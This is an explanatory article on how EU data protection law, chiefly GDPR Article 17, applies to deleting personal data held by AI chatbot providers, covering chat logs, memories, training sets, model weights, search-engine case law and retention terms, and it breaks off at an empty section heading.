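# Deleting personal data from AI chatbots under EU law: users, people without accounts, and training data

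## What chatbot providers hold about people, and who may ask them to delete it

Since May 2018, the European Union's data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has given people rights over the information that organisations hold about them, including the right to see it, correct it and, in certain cases, have it deleted. Article 17 sets out the right to deletion, which lawyers call the right to erasure and most other people call the right to be forgotten. People now use it against the companies behind AI chatbots such as ChatGPT (OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic), Gemini (Google) and Meta AI. It works unevenly there because these companies hold information about people in several forms, some of which have no file under anyone's name.

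The law covers personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identified or identifiable living person. Public information counts, such as a phone number on a web page, and so does false information, such as a chatbot's incorrect statement that a named teacher went to prison. The organisation that decides why and how to use the data is called the controller, and it has to answer requests about the data. For the consumer version of a chatbot, the controller is normally the provider, the company that runs the chatbot.

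### Three people who might ask

People can ask a chatbot provider to delete their personal data even if they are not customers. Marta, an invented example, is a bookkeeper in Porto who has had a ChatGPT account for two years. She pays by card and has asked about her tax return, her migraines and her divorce.

Jonas, a student in Leipzig, pasted his CV into the ChatGPT website for advice without logging in, which makes him a logged-out user. According to OpenAI's help article *The ChatGPT home page*, people in Europe can use ChatGPT this way, but they get one conversation at a time and cannot save it unless they log in or create an account.

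Ilse, a retired teacher in Ghent, has never used a chatbot. The GDPR protects non-users like her just as it protects the other two. A local newspaper once covered her dispute with a school board, and the article is still online. OpenAI could also receive data about her through her nephew, who uses ChatGPT. He may describe her in a prompt. He may nominate her as his "trusted contact", an optional support feature, and OpenAI may then receive her name, email address or phone number, according to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*. If he lets the app import his phone's address book, OpenAI converts Ilse's number into a code (a "hash"), stores the code with his account, and keeps checking whether someone with that number has signed up.

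OpenAI warns people in Ilse's position that their rights over this data may be limited because the import lasts only seconds. That is a fair point about the address book, which OpenAI deletes after matching, but a weak one about the codes, since it may keep them. Matching only works if the same number always produces the same code, so OpenAI ought to be able to find Ilse's code if she supplies her number.

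### Where the data lies

Account details are the easiest to find. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, updated in August 2026, lists the name, contact details, date of birth and payment information that a user supplies, and the data the company collects automatically, such as the IP address, device identifiers and times of access. Marta's email address should be enough to find all of it. For Jonas there are only the technical records and some cookies.

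Chat logs hold the prompts, the uploaded files and the answers. Marta's are stored under her account. Jonas's CV has his name in it, but there is no account to file it under. Google makes the same distinction for Gemini. According to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and the accompanying questions and answers, Google does not associate signed-out chats with a Google Account, and its general privacy policy governs them instead. If Ilse appears in chat logs at all, it is in other people's chats, and a provider would have to search those private conversations for her name to find her.

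Saved memories are notes that a chatbot keeps in a user's account to personalise its answers in later conversations. A Gemini user can see the summary by typing "What do you know about me?" and can then edit or delete it. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* describes separate settings for memory and for the use of chats in training, so a user can turn one off and leave the other on.

Copies for human review are harder to trace. Employees and contractors read some chats to judge the quality of answers or to look into abuse. Google cuts the link to the user's account before it sends chats to outside reviewers, and it keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals. OpenAI also exempts from deletion any chats that it has already "de-identified" and separated from the account. Cutting the link helps protect Marta's identity from reviewers, but it also removes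 the means of finding her copy. A chat that mentions her street, her employer and her husband's name may still identify her without an account number.

A training set is the text and other material a model learns from. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists three sources: the public internet, material from partner companies, and what users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. Ilse's newspaper article could come from the first source and Marta's chats from the third, since OpenAI turns sharing on by default for its personal plans. Anthropic uses consumer chats if the user allows it, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

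A training set is text, so in principle someone could search it for a name, but its size makes that difficult. OpenAI reports trillions of tokens, or short chunks of text, in its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*. A search would also turn up everyone who shares the name. Anthropic says that it does not link personal data in its training material to specific individuals, and that this limits what it can find when somebody asks. France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, suggests a workaround in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026). A developer can index its scraped pages by web address and ask the person for the addresses of pages that concern them. The CNIL does not read the GDPR as requiring developers to keep such an index.

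A chatbot can answer from live web search using pages its model was never trained on. If a neighbour asks about Ilse, the chatbot may run a search, fetch the newspaper article and summarise it. OpenAI uses separate crawlers for gathering training material and for search, according to Axios' *What OpenAI knows about you* (2024). CNIL warns that people can easily mistake an answer based on search for proof that the model contains their data. Deleting Ilse's data from every training set would not change the neighbour's answer, because anyone can still find the article by searching for her name.

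An output filter is a check outside the model that stops certain information from appearing in answers. One simple kind uses a list of blocked names, which providers build from people's requests. Ilse's successful request could therefore put her name into a file that did not contain it before, and the provider can search that file by name. CNIL prefers general rules that detect and mask personal data, and asks providers who do keep a list to secure it. OpenAI also keeps a record of each erasure request to show that it complied.

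### How a model is made, and why it is not a database

The remaining place is the model itself. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and code that uses them to predict the next token in a text. OpenAI explains training with the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." At first, the model's predictions are close to random. The training program compares each prediction with the word that follows and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more likely next time. It repeats this across an enormous amount of text.

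Anthropic's notice for non-users calls this stage pre-training. In the next stage, post-training, Anthropic has people rate the model's answers and adjusts the weights further to make the model more helpful and safer. When someone asks a question, the program gives the model the question and any saved memories or web pages, and the model produces an answer one token at a time. It chooses each token partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers.

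Training on the article about Ilse changed a great many of the model's weights by tiny amounts, as did training on every other text. No particular weight is about her, whereas a database would have a row for her that a clerk could find by name and delete without changing anyone else's. CNIL describes the contribution of each piece of data as diffuse and says researchers are still working on ways to trace it. A provider can question the model and see what it produces, but the result is uncertain because a model can produce a plausible sentence about a retired teacher in Ghent from general patterns alone.

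A model's weights can retain information about people. *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of erasure and correction in machine learning, cites a series of experiments in which models gave out personal data from their training sets, sometimes word for word. OpenAI's comparison of its model to a well-read teacher who explains ideas without reproducing the books is therefore too generous. OpenAI itself removes duplicate texts partly to lower the risk that its models repeat their training data. Whether the law should treat weights as personal data is disputed. The EDPB (2024), the board of Europe's data protection regulators, has said only that a model trained on personal data cannot always be assumed to be anonymous.

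### Legal bases and rights

A controller needs a legal ground for everything it does with personal data. Article 6 GDPR lists six, of which three matter most for chatbots: the person's consent, a contract with the person, and the legitimate interest of the controller or someone else, which counts only if the person's interests do not outweigh it. All three can apply to a single conversation. When Marta types a prompt, OpenAI relies on its contract with her to answer it and on legitimate interest to train models on it. If she were on a free plan with personalised advertising, it would rely on her consent for the advertising.

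The ground matters because several rights depend on it. CNIL lists them by article:

- access to the data and a copy of it (Article 15)
- correction of inaccurate data (Article 16)
- erasure, under conditions of its own (Article 17)
- restriction, which limits what the controller may do with the data (Article 18)
- portability, a copy to take to another service, only where the ground is consent or contract (Article 20)
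- objection, only where the ground is legitimate interest or a public task (Article 21)
- withdrawal of consent, where there was consent in the first place (Article 7(3))

Ilse never agreed to anything and has no contract with any provider. OpenAI and Google both rely on legitimate interest to process her newspaper article, so she has the right to object but not the right to portability. The CNIL considers that people can exercise their rights over training sets, and also over the model unless it is anonymous.

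### Regulators, and companies based outside the EU

Each EU country has a supervisory authority, an independent regulator that handles complaints and can fine companies or order them to change what they do. Ireland's is the Data Protection Commission, France's is the CNIL and Italy's is the Garante. They agree on common positions in the European Data Protection Board (EDPB).

The main chatbot companies are American, but the GDPR still applies to them under Article 3. It covers any company that handles personal data in the context of an establishment in the EU, wherever the servers are. It also covers a company with no EU establishment if it offers goods or services, even free ones, to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. Having a website that Europeans can open is not enough. The GDPR would be harder to apply to a company with no European office or users that had copied Ilse's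 article into a training set, because her lawyer would have to argue that this amounted to monitoring her.

For the large providers the point is settled, because they have set up Irish companies. OpenAI Ireland and Anthropic Ireland are the controllers for people in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), and Google Ireland provides Gemini there. Legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier notes in *Generative AI and Data Protection* that before OpenAI had its Dublin office, the authority of every member state could act against it on its own territory, and the Garante's case led to a temporary ban on ChatGPT in Italy. A company with its main establishment in Dublin deals chiefly with the Irish regulator, though Marta can still send her complaint to the Portuguese one.

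### When the chatbot belongs to someone else's service

Much chatbot use happens at work or inside another company's product, and deletion requests then usually have to go to the employer or that company instead of the chatbot provider. The February 2025 version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* gave the examples of an employer that provides staff with Claude accounts and an app that runs on Claude. In both, the business customer is the controller, and Anthropic is a processor, a company that handles data on the controller's behalf. OpenAI's consumer policy doesn't cover content it processes for business customers, and OpenAI sends people in managed workspaces to the workspace's owner if they want to export their data or delete their account.

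If Marta had opened even a personal ChatGPT workspace with her work email address, she could lose access to it when she changed jobs, so OpenAI advises using a private address.

The training set and the weights do not move to the customer in this way. Suppose a bank builds a help chatbot on Claude, and the chatbot misstates Ilse's finances. If the mistake comes from a customer file that the bank connected to the chatbot, CNIL would send her to the bank. If it comes from the model's training, Anthropic holds the source. Ilse cannot tell which. Grasshoff and colleagues point out that she does not have to know before she asks, but that companies in these supply chains rarely know of any company more than one step away, so a request sent to the wrong company may go no further.

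The table gives what a provider may hold in each place about each kind of person, and how it could find it.

| Place | Account holder | Logged-out user | Non-user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account details | Yes, by email address | Technical records and cookies only | Only contact details that a user supplied |
| Chat logs | Yes, through the account | Yes, but under no account | Only in other people's chats |
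| Saved memories | Yes, through the account | No | Only in other people's memories |
| Copies for human review | Possibly, cut off from the account | Possibly, under no account | Only in other people's chats |
| Training sets | Possibly; hard to search | Possibly; hard to search | Likely if named on public pages; easier with a web address |
| Weights | Possibly; no lookup, only test questions | Same | Same |
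| Pages from live web search | If named online; by name | Same | Same |
| Filter lists | If the provider blocks the name; by name | Same | Same |

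## When the law requires a provider to erase data or stop using it

A provider that can find someone's data has to delete it only if one of the six grounds in Article 17(1) GDPR applies and none of the five exceptions in Article 17(3) does. Most disputes over chatbots are about one ground (a successful objection) and one exception (freedom of expression and information).

### The six grounds

One ground is enough. Under *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), which is the GDPR's formal title, a controller must erase personal data without undue delay if:

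- (a) it no longer needs the data for the purpose it collected it for
- (b) the person withdraws consent and the controller has no other legal basis
- (c) the person objects under Article 21 and the controller has no overriding reason to continue
- (d) the controller has used the data unlawfully
- (e) EU or national law obliges the controller to delete it
- (f) the controller collected the data while offering an online service to a child

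The ground that fits depends mostly on the provider's legal basis.

| What the provider does | Legal basis | Ground that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Stores Marta's chats so that she can return to them | Contract | (a), once she no longer wants them |
| Shows a free user personalised advertising | Consent | (b) |
| Trains a model on Marta's chats | Legitimate interest | (c) |
| Trains a model on the article about Ilse | Legitimate interest | (c), or (d) if the article contains sensitive data |

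Ilse seems to have a good argument under ground (a), since OpenAI has presumably finished training on her article. But a company that keeps training new models can reply that it needs the text for the next one.

Ground (d) is stronger where it applies. Article 9 prohibits the use of special category data, such as health information, unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or the person having manifestly made the information public. If the newspaper mentioned Ilse's depression, she did not publish that herself, so OpenAI would need another exception. The CNIL gives a similar example of a person who points out to a developer that its training set holds sensitive data about them.

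Withdrawing consent, which is ground (b), does not make earlier use of the data unlawful, so a model that a provider trained while it had consent does not become unlawful because of the withdrawal.

### Objection

Ilse would rely on ground (c), which requires her first to object under Article 21(1). She has to give reasons that relate to her particular situation, so a general dislike of AI would not be enough. She could write that the dispute ended years ago and that former pupils still raise it because chatbots mention it.

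OpenAI must then stop using the data unless it can show compelling legitimate grounds that override her interests, or needs the data for legal claims. Under the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced, the person objecting had to show compelling grounds. OpenAI therefore cannot reject her objection just by saying that it has a legitimate interest in training models. It needed a legitimate interest to use her data in the first place, and Article 21 lets her object even when it has one. If OpenAI cannot show more than that, the objection succeeds, and ground (c) requires it to erase the data as well as stop using it.

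The GDPR does not define "compelling". The CNIL accepts that the cost and difficulty of retraining a model can count against a request. It considers them under the developer's freedom to conduct a business and weighs them against the sensitivity of the data and the harm that disclosure could do. This is practical, but it stretches the wording of Article 21, which refers to grounds for the processing. The expense of stopping does not justify the processing itself.

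For direct marketing there is no weighing. If Marta objects to OpenAI using her data to advertise to her, it has to stop.

### The exceptions

Under Article 17(3), a controller may keep only the data it needs for one of the listed purposes, so an exception rarely covers all the data it holds about a person.

If tax law requires OpenAI to keep Marta's invoices, the exception for legal obligations lets it keep those but not her chats about her divorce. The obligation must come from EU or member state law. An order from an American court would not qualify, so a provider that wanted to keep data to comply with one would have to rely on the separate exception for establishing, exercising or defending legal claims, which does not have this limit.

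The exception for research and statistics applies only if erasure would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. Even if a provider could present the training of a commercial model as research, it would have trouble showing that losing one newspaper article would have that effect. The remaining minor exception concerns public health.

Freedom of expression and information is the exception that matters most. Newspapers have the strongest claim to it, because Article 85 requires EU countries to exempt journalism from data protection rules where the two conflict. Ilse would probably lose an erasure claim against her local paper. A chatbot provider does no reporting, but Article 17(3)(a) is not limited to journalists and also protects the public's interest in receiving information. The search engine cases below mainly concern how much weight that interest has.

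Article 12 gives the provider one month to grant or refuse a request, or up to three months if the request is complex or the provider has received many. If it refuses, it must give reasons and tell the person about their right to complain to a regulator or go to court.

### Correction and restriction

Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, if necessary by adding a statement. This right to rectification does not depend on any of the six grounds for erasure, and the exceptions in Article 17(3) do not apply to it. If a chatbot says that the school board dismissed Ilse when she had retired, she has a right to correction whether or not OpenAI had good reasons to train on the article.

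Deletion might make this kind of error worse, because a model with less information about Ilse may guess more. It is harder to say how a provider could correct a sentence that its model generates anew each time, and the Austrian privacy group noyb has filed complaints about this problem.

When data is restricted under Article 18, the controller may store it but, with narrow exceptions, may not otherwise use it. A person can ask for restriction while the controller checks whether the data is accurate or whether the controller's grounds for using it outweigh the person's objection. Restriction also helps someone who wants to sue over a chatbot's answer and needs the provider to keep the log as evidence.

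A provider can easily freeze a chat log during a check, but not one person's contribution to a model's weights. For a model, the nearest equivalent would be to block answers about that person until the check is over.

### The search engine cases

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretation of EU law binds national courts, has developed most of the law on deleting public information in cases against Google. These cases are about delisting, which means removing a link from the results of a search for someone's name.

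**Google Spain (C-131/12).** In 1998 the Spanish newspaper La Vanguardia printed notices for an auction of Mario Costeja González's property, which the authorities had seized over social security debts. Years later, a Google search for his name still brought up the pages. The newspaper refused his request to remove them, according to EU Law Radar's *Case C-131/12, Google Spain*. The Spanish regulator rejected his complaint against the newspaper but upheld the one against Google.

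In *Google Spain SL v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* (2014), the CJEU held that Google was a controller because it decided why and how its search engine used personal data. The court rejected Google's argument that it did not qualify because it did not know which of the pages it indexed contained personal data and had no control over them. A search on a name also gave anyone a structured overview of a person's life from scattered pages, which the newspaper had not done.

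Google therefore had to weigh delisting requests itself, even where the page was lawful and stayed online. True information could become irrelevant or excessive over time, and the person making the request did not have to show that the link had harmed them. As a rule, the person's rights outweighed both Google's economic interest and the public's interest in finding the page by name, unless a particular reason, such as the person's role in public life, justified keeping the link.

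In *GC and Others* (C-136/17), four people had asked Google to remove links from searches on their names. One link led to a satirical photomontage of a woman standing in a local election, and another led to an article that named a man as a spokesman for the Church of Scientology. The third person had been investigated over party funding, but the investigation ended without a trial. The fourth had been convicted of sexually assaulting children. Google refused all four requests, and the CNIL agreed with Google in each case, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Key Findings From the Latest ‘Right To Be Forgotten’ Cases*.

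In *GC v Google* (2019), the CJEU held that the strict rules on special category data and criminal convictions also apply to search engines once someone asks for a link to be removed. Google may keep a link to such data only if it is strictly necessary to protect the freedom of information of people who might search for it. Reports of criminal proceedings count as data about offences even if no conviction followed.

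The Court listed factors to weigh when deciding whether to remove links to old reports that no longer match a person's legal situation. They include the seriousness of the offence, the outcome, the time passed, the person's public role and the consequences for them. Even if a link stays, Google must order the results so that the person's current legal position comes first.

The CNIL had fined Google €100,000 for delisting only on its European sites. In *Google v CNIL* (C-507/17, 2019), the CJEU held that EU law requires delisting on the versions of the search engine for all EU countries, but not worldwide. Google must also prevent, or at least seriously discourage, people searching from within the EU from getting round the delisting. The CNIL responded that EU law does not prohibit worldwide delisting either, and that a regulator could still order it where a case justified it (DataGuidance,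 2019).

In **TU and RE v Google (C-460/20)**, two managers of a group of investment companies wanted Google to delist articles that attacked their business model, and said the articles were false. Google replied that it could not tell whether they were. In December 2022 the CJEU held that the person requesting delisting must show that the information, or more than a minor part of it, is manifestly inaccurate. They need to provide only the evidence they can reasonably be expected to find, and do not need a court judgment against the publisher.

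The search engine does not have to investigate whether a report is false. If the evidence that it is false is sufficient, the search engine must delist it, because freedom of information does not protect a false report. If the falsehood is not obvious, the search engine may refuse, and the person can turn to a regulator or a court.

This only works if people can submit evidence. According to Adnkronos' *Diritto all'oblio, il Tribunale di Milano ordina a Google* (2026), a court in Milan ordered Google to let people send documents with their delisting requests and to explain refusals clearly, and set a deadline of 15 November 2026.

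### How far the cases fit a chatbot

All four judgments concern search engines' lists of links to other people's pages, whereas a chatbot writes statements itself.

The reasoning about Google's search engine applies most closely when a chatbot searches the web before it answers. The provider decides why and how this happens, as Google did. The effect on privacy is at least as strong, because a neighbour who searches for Ilse's name has to open the links and piece the story together, while a chatbot does this for him and returns a paragraph. The same remedy is also possible, since the provider can leave the article out of answers to questions that name Ilse, and the neighbour could still find it by asking about the school board.

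A provider also could not shift the responsibility to the newspaper for not blocking its crawler. The CJEU held that Google was responsible for its index even though publishers could opt out, because Google still decided what the index was for. The same reasoning applies equally to a chatbot provider.

When the model answers from its weights alone, there is no link to remove and often no identifiable source. The missing source matters most for the burden of proof. In TU and RE, Google had linked to a publisher's article, and the Court did not want search engines to delist disputed content simply to avoid investigating it. A chatbot's false statement may have no publisher behind it. Article 5 GDPR also requires the controller to keep its data accurate and to be able to show that it complies. On that view, the provider should have to show that the statement has a basis.

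The counterargument is that OpenAI is no better placed than Google to find out what happened at a school in Ghent, and that if every complaint succeeded automatically, people with something to hide could get true statements removed. A reasonable compromise would be for the provider to look for a source first. If it finds one, the person complaining can reasonably bear the burden of proof set in TU and RE. If it finds none, there is no report for freedom of information to protect, and the provider should stop the chatbot from making the statement.

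GC and Others is also hard to apply to chatbots. Search engines must apply the strict rules on sensitive data only when someone asks, so they need not check the whole web in advance. Chatbot providers would like the same treatment and can argue that checking everything in advance is just as impossible for them. But the concession suits live search better than training, because providers copy and filter their training sets before using them, which gives them more opportunity than a search engine has to remove sensitive data.

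Finally, delisting affects only searches on one name by people in the EU, and it leaves the page online. An output filter that blocks one piece of information about one person can come close to this. Removing the information from the model's weights would affect answers to any question from any country, which is more than the Court required in Google v CNIL. A provider could use this to argue for filters, though the argument is weaker when the information is false, because people outside the EU lose nothing of value when it is removed.

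### ChatGPT as a search engine under the Digital Services Act

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), now treats ChatGPT as a search engine. The DSA regulates online platforms and search engines, with the strictest duties for those that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a "Very Large Online Search Engine" on 31 August 2026, according to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. ChatGPT was the first generative AI service to come under these rules, as Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* notes.

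The DSA's definition of a search engine covers services that let users search, in principle, all websites and that return results in any format. Before the Commission's decision on ChatGPT, Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that "any format" includes written answers as well as lists of links. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it can respond to prompts by searching the web, according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026).

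ChatGPT's designation under the Digital Services Act (DSA) is based on its search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, put that function's EU users at 159.1 million, only part of ChatGPT's audience, since the chatbot often answers without searching. The decision does not appear to separate the two functions. Vermeulen and Lemoine think OpenAI may still have to cover the chat function in its risk assessments as a "related system", but it is an open question whether the Commission will ever designate that function in its own right. OpenAI's statement, quoted in PYMNTS' *ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU*, refers only to "ChatGPT search".

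The designation gives someone like Ilse no new right to deletion. From January 2027 OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks that its service poses to society, including risks to fundamental rights, but the DSA leaves the GDPR's rules on personal data unchanged. The designation does help her argument, because if OpenAI accepts that ChatGPT search is a search service, it will find it hard to maintain that the Google cases are irrelevant to it. Those cases would apply even without the designation, since the CJEU based its reasoning on what Google did with the data. The designation doesn't resolve how the law applies to answers from the model's weights.

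### An old conviction, step by step

Matej is a fictional office manager in Košice. In 2016 a court fined him €500 for inflating travel expenses at a previous job, and a local news site reported it. He has never held a public role. When people type his name and town into ChatGPT, it mentions the conviction, sometimes with a link to the article and sometimes without. He asks OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from mentioning it.

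1. **The data.** The conviction is personal data, and OpenAI Ireland is the controller. Article 10 adds a special rule for convictions, which private companies may use only if EU or national law authorises it.
2. **The ground.** OpenAI relies on legitimate interest, so Matej can object and use ground (c). He can also argue under ground (d) that OpenAI has breached Article 10. After GC and Others, that argument would probably lead to the same question, which is whether the public needs this information.
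3. **His situation.** He writes that he is a private person, that he paid the fine ten years ago, and that a landlord turned him down after asking a chatbot about him. He does not have to prove that he suffered harm, but the landlord makes his particular situation easy to see.
4. **OpenAI's grounds.** OpenAI can say that news articles make its models more useful. This may explain why it trains on news sites, but not why an answer about Matej has to include his conviction. Its commercial interest is not enough either.
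5. **The exceptions.** No law requires OpenAI to keep the information, and there is no legal claim. That leaves freedom of information, and the factors from GC and Others favour Matej: the offence was minor, the case is closed, ten years have passed and he has no public role.
6. **The result.** OpenAI should stop ChatGPT from mentioning the conviction in answers about him and from citing the article in them. The news site can keep the article online. Whether OpenAI must also remove it from the training set and the weights is a separate question, because the effort involved then counts for more.

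If ChatGPT says that Matej went to prison, his case is simpler because he can send the judgment, which shows that the court only fined him. That would meet even the demanding standard in TU and RE. The CNIL also gives a false accusation of a crime as an example of harm that can justify an objection.

Now suppose Matej is standing for mayor. The data, the legal basis and his right to object are the same, but the results of steps 4 and 5 change. A mayor controls a budget, so voters have good reason to want to know that a candidate once cheated on expenses. OpenAI can argue that the information is strictly necessary for voters, and it could probably refuse to remove it.

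The request would be harder to refuse if the conviction were for cycling while drunk, because that offence has little to do with the office. Matej also could not expect OpenAI to retrain its model for him. The CNIL considers that a developer may in principle reject a public figure's request for retraining when it is very expensive and the model gives people proper information about that person's public functions.

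OpenAI would still have to get the facts right. An answer that mentions the conviction should make clear that it led to a fine and was ten years ago. If Matej loses the election and goes back to managing an office, he can object again, and OpenAI would have to assess his objection based on his situation at that time.

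## What happens when an account holder deletes chats or an account

ChatGPT account holders can delete a conversation with a button, without citing the GDPR. This removes the copy that OpenAI stores under their account, but not any copies of the same information in saved memories, uploaded files or training data. They can ask OpenAI to erase those through its privacy portal or by email. OpenAI must then answer within the legal deadline and give reasons for anything it keeps.

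### One deleted chat

Suppose she deletes her conversation about migraines on 1 December 2026. It disappears from her account at once. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company then schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, so by 31 December. OpenAI's support staff cannot restore it in the meantime. Archiving the chat would only have hidden it from the sidebar. If ChatGPT had used data from a connected app in the conversation, OpenAI would delete that data only with the chat, even if she had disconnected the app.

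OpenAI mentions backups only for files in business workspaces, where backups may hold a deleted file for up to 30 more days. Permanent deletion of personal chats from its systems ought to include backups, but Marta would have to ask OpenAI to be sure.

OpenAI makes three exceptions to the 30 days: for security, for legal duties and for chats it has already de-identified.

The security exception lets OpenAI keep content that broke its rules, and it sets no maximum period. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, Anthropic keeps chats for up to two years if its automated systems flag them as violations, and keeps the scores those systems gave them for up to seven. Anthropic may therefore hold a conversation's score for five years after deleting the text that could show the score was wrong.

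Article 17(3) contains no exception for security. A provider would have to argue that it still needs the chat to prevent abuse, so that ground (a) for erasure does not apply. Where no law obliges it to keep the data, OpenAI relies on legitimate interest to keep it for this purpose, so Marta can object. OpenAI would probably win if she had used her account to write phishing emails, but probably not if a filter had flagged the migraine chat by mistake.

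The legal exception covers payment records and court demands such as subpoenas.

The exception for de-identified chats affects the most people because it applies to anyone who allows training. OpenAI does not say in its policy how soon after a conversation it unlinks a chat from the account, so Marta cannot tell whether she deleted hers in time.

The GDPR has no "de-identified" category. It does not cover anonymous information, but it does cover pseudonymised data, which can be linked to a person using additional information. If the details in Marta's copy still identify her, she can ask for its erasure. The exact wording of the chat would help OpenAI most in finding the copy, so she should export her data before she deletes anything.

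### Temporary chats, memories and files

A temporary chat does not appear in the history or create memories, and OpenAI does not use it for training. OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes, or longer if it has a safety or legal reason. Marta can let a temporary chat use her existing memories. If she saves the chat, it becomes an ordinary chat and her training setting applies to it.

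ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from chats, so a note such as "has migraines" may remain after the user deletes the chat it came from. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* advises users to delete both the memory and the chat where they first shared the information, along with any files or connected apps that contain it. OpenAI may keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days.

Some of ChatGPT's memory controls delete less than a user might expect. "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to something less often but does not delete the source. The memory summary may omit details, so Marta cannot rely on it as a full list. If she turns memory back on after wiping her memories, ChatGPT may build new ones from any chats she kept.

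Files are stored separately too. Marta's tax return may still be in her ChatGPT library after she deletes the chat she uploaded it to, and she has to delete it there as well. If she gave it to a custom GPT (a version of ChatGPT that users set up for a particular task), OpenAI keeps it until she deletes the custom GPT. A file in a project stays until she deletes the file or the project. In each case, the 30 days start only after that deletion.

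### Shared links

Marta once sent her sister a link to a chat about the divorce. Anyone with the link can open the chat, and the link doesn't expire. If Marta deletes the chat, the link stops working. But if her sister used the link to continue the conversation, ChatGPT made a private copy in the sister's account, and that copy remains, according to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*. Marta's data is then in someone else's chats, as Ilse's is.

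Strangers may also have copies. In 2025, a researcher collected nearly 100,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had set to public and Google had indexed, according to 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google*. The conversations included confidential contracts and questions about relationships. A researcher also found more than 130,000 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and other chatbots on the Internet Archive, which stores copies of web pages, according to 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable*.

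OpenAI has since removed the option to make shared chats searchable. Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won’t show up on Google anymore* warned that deleting a link might not clear it from search engines straight away.

Under Article 17(2) GDPR, a controller that has made data public and must erase it also has to take reasonable steps to tell other controllers that the person wants links and copies removed. But OpenAI could reply that Marta made the chat public herself by creating the link, so she would do better to ask Google and the Internet Archive directly.

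### The whole account

Deleting a ChatGPT account removes everything under it within 30 days, except "a limited set of data" that OpenAI may keep for longer where the law requires or permits it (*Deleting your ChatGPT account*). "Permits" is broader than "requires" because it also covers data that OpenAI has a defensible reason, but no obligation, to keep.

Before deleting her account, Marta should cancel any subscription she bought through Apple or Google Play. Deleting the account does not cancel an Apple subscription. It does remove links to shared conversations, but OpenAI tells users to delete links to scheduled tasks themselves beforehand.

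Someone who can no longer log in can ask for deletion through OpenAI's privacy portal, but must verify the email address or phone number on the account. Without access to either, OpenAI's support team has to review who owns the account. These checks are inconvenient, but they help stop someone else, such as an ex-husband, from deleting the account holder's records.

OpenAI removes the phone number of a deleted consumer account after 30 days, unless it had disabled the account for breaking its rules. People can use the same number to verify the first developer key on at most three accounts, and deleting an account does not reset the count. OpenAI must therefore keep some record of the numbers used for this, perhaps as a code.

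### Why switching off training is different

Marta can turn off "Improve the model for everyone" in her settings and keep all her chats, because the setting only controls whether OpenAI may use her conversations to train its models. She can delete a chat separately, with the setting on or off, to have OpenAI remove it.

According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company will not train on new conversations once a user opts out. It does not promise the same for chats Marta wrote while the training setting was on. She would have to delete those to keep them out of future training, and deletion would not remove copies OpenAI had already de-identified. Anthropic, by contrast, stops using stored chats as well as new ones in future training runs once a user turns training off, according to its *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*.

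Deleting chats or an account does not change a model that has already been trained. Anthropic says this and adds that the data also stays in training runs that have already started. Removing the data's influence from a model's weights is a separate technical problem. Training on chats relies on legitimate interest as its legal basis, so a user can also object to it under Article 21 of the GDPR, for past chats as well as new ones.

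The setting does not cover all training. If Marta gives an answer a thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation even though she has opted out. Voice mode has its own training control, as does the additional material that Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, takes from a user's working environment. During sessions in a special access programme for sensitive security work, OpenAI may train on a user's content whatever the setting. Anthropic may use chats that its systems flag for safety review to train internal safety models, according to its *Is my data used for model training?*.

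The table gives the terms for personal accounts. Its figures do not apply to Google, Meta, Microsoft or Mistral, which set their own terms.

| | OpenAI (August to December 2026) | Anthropic (June to August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Training on chats | On by default for Free, Plus and Pro | Only if the user allows it |
| Retention with training off | Until the user deletes the chat | No fixed limit; the user can delete at any time |
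| Retention with training on | Until the user deletes the chat; no stated limit for de-identified copies | De-identified copies for up to 5 years |
| Time to purge a deleted chat | Within 30 days, with exceptions | Within 30 days, with exceptions |
| Effect of switching training off | No training on new conversations | No training on new or stored chats in future runs |
| Chats already in training | Deletion does not reach de-identified copies | They stay in current runs and trained models |
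| Temporary or incognito chats | No training; kept for up to 30 days | No training |
| Chats with user feedback | Training possible even after opting out | Kept for up to 5 years; training possible |

When Anthropic announced its five-year retention period in 2025, it said that people who declined training would stay on its "existing 30-day data retention period". The 30 days are the time Anthropic takes to purge a chat after the user deletes it. Chats that the user doesn't delete stay in the history. The five years apply to new and resumed chats, so reopening an old conversation can bring it under the longer period.

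Anthropic also promises not to use deleted chats to train future models. To keep that promise, it must either go back to the stored chats for each training run or be able to recognise the training copy of a deleted chat. If it can recognise the copy, the copy is not anonymous, and the GDPR covers it for the whole five years.

### The people who read chats

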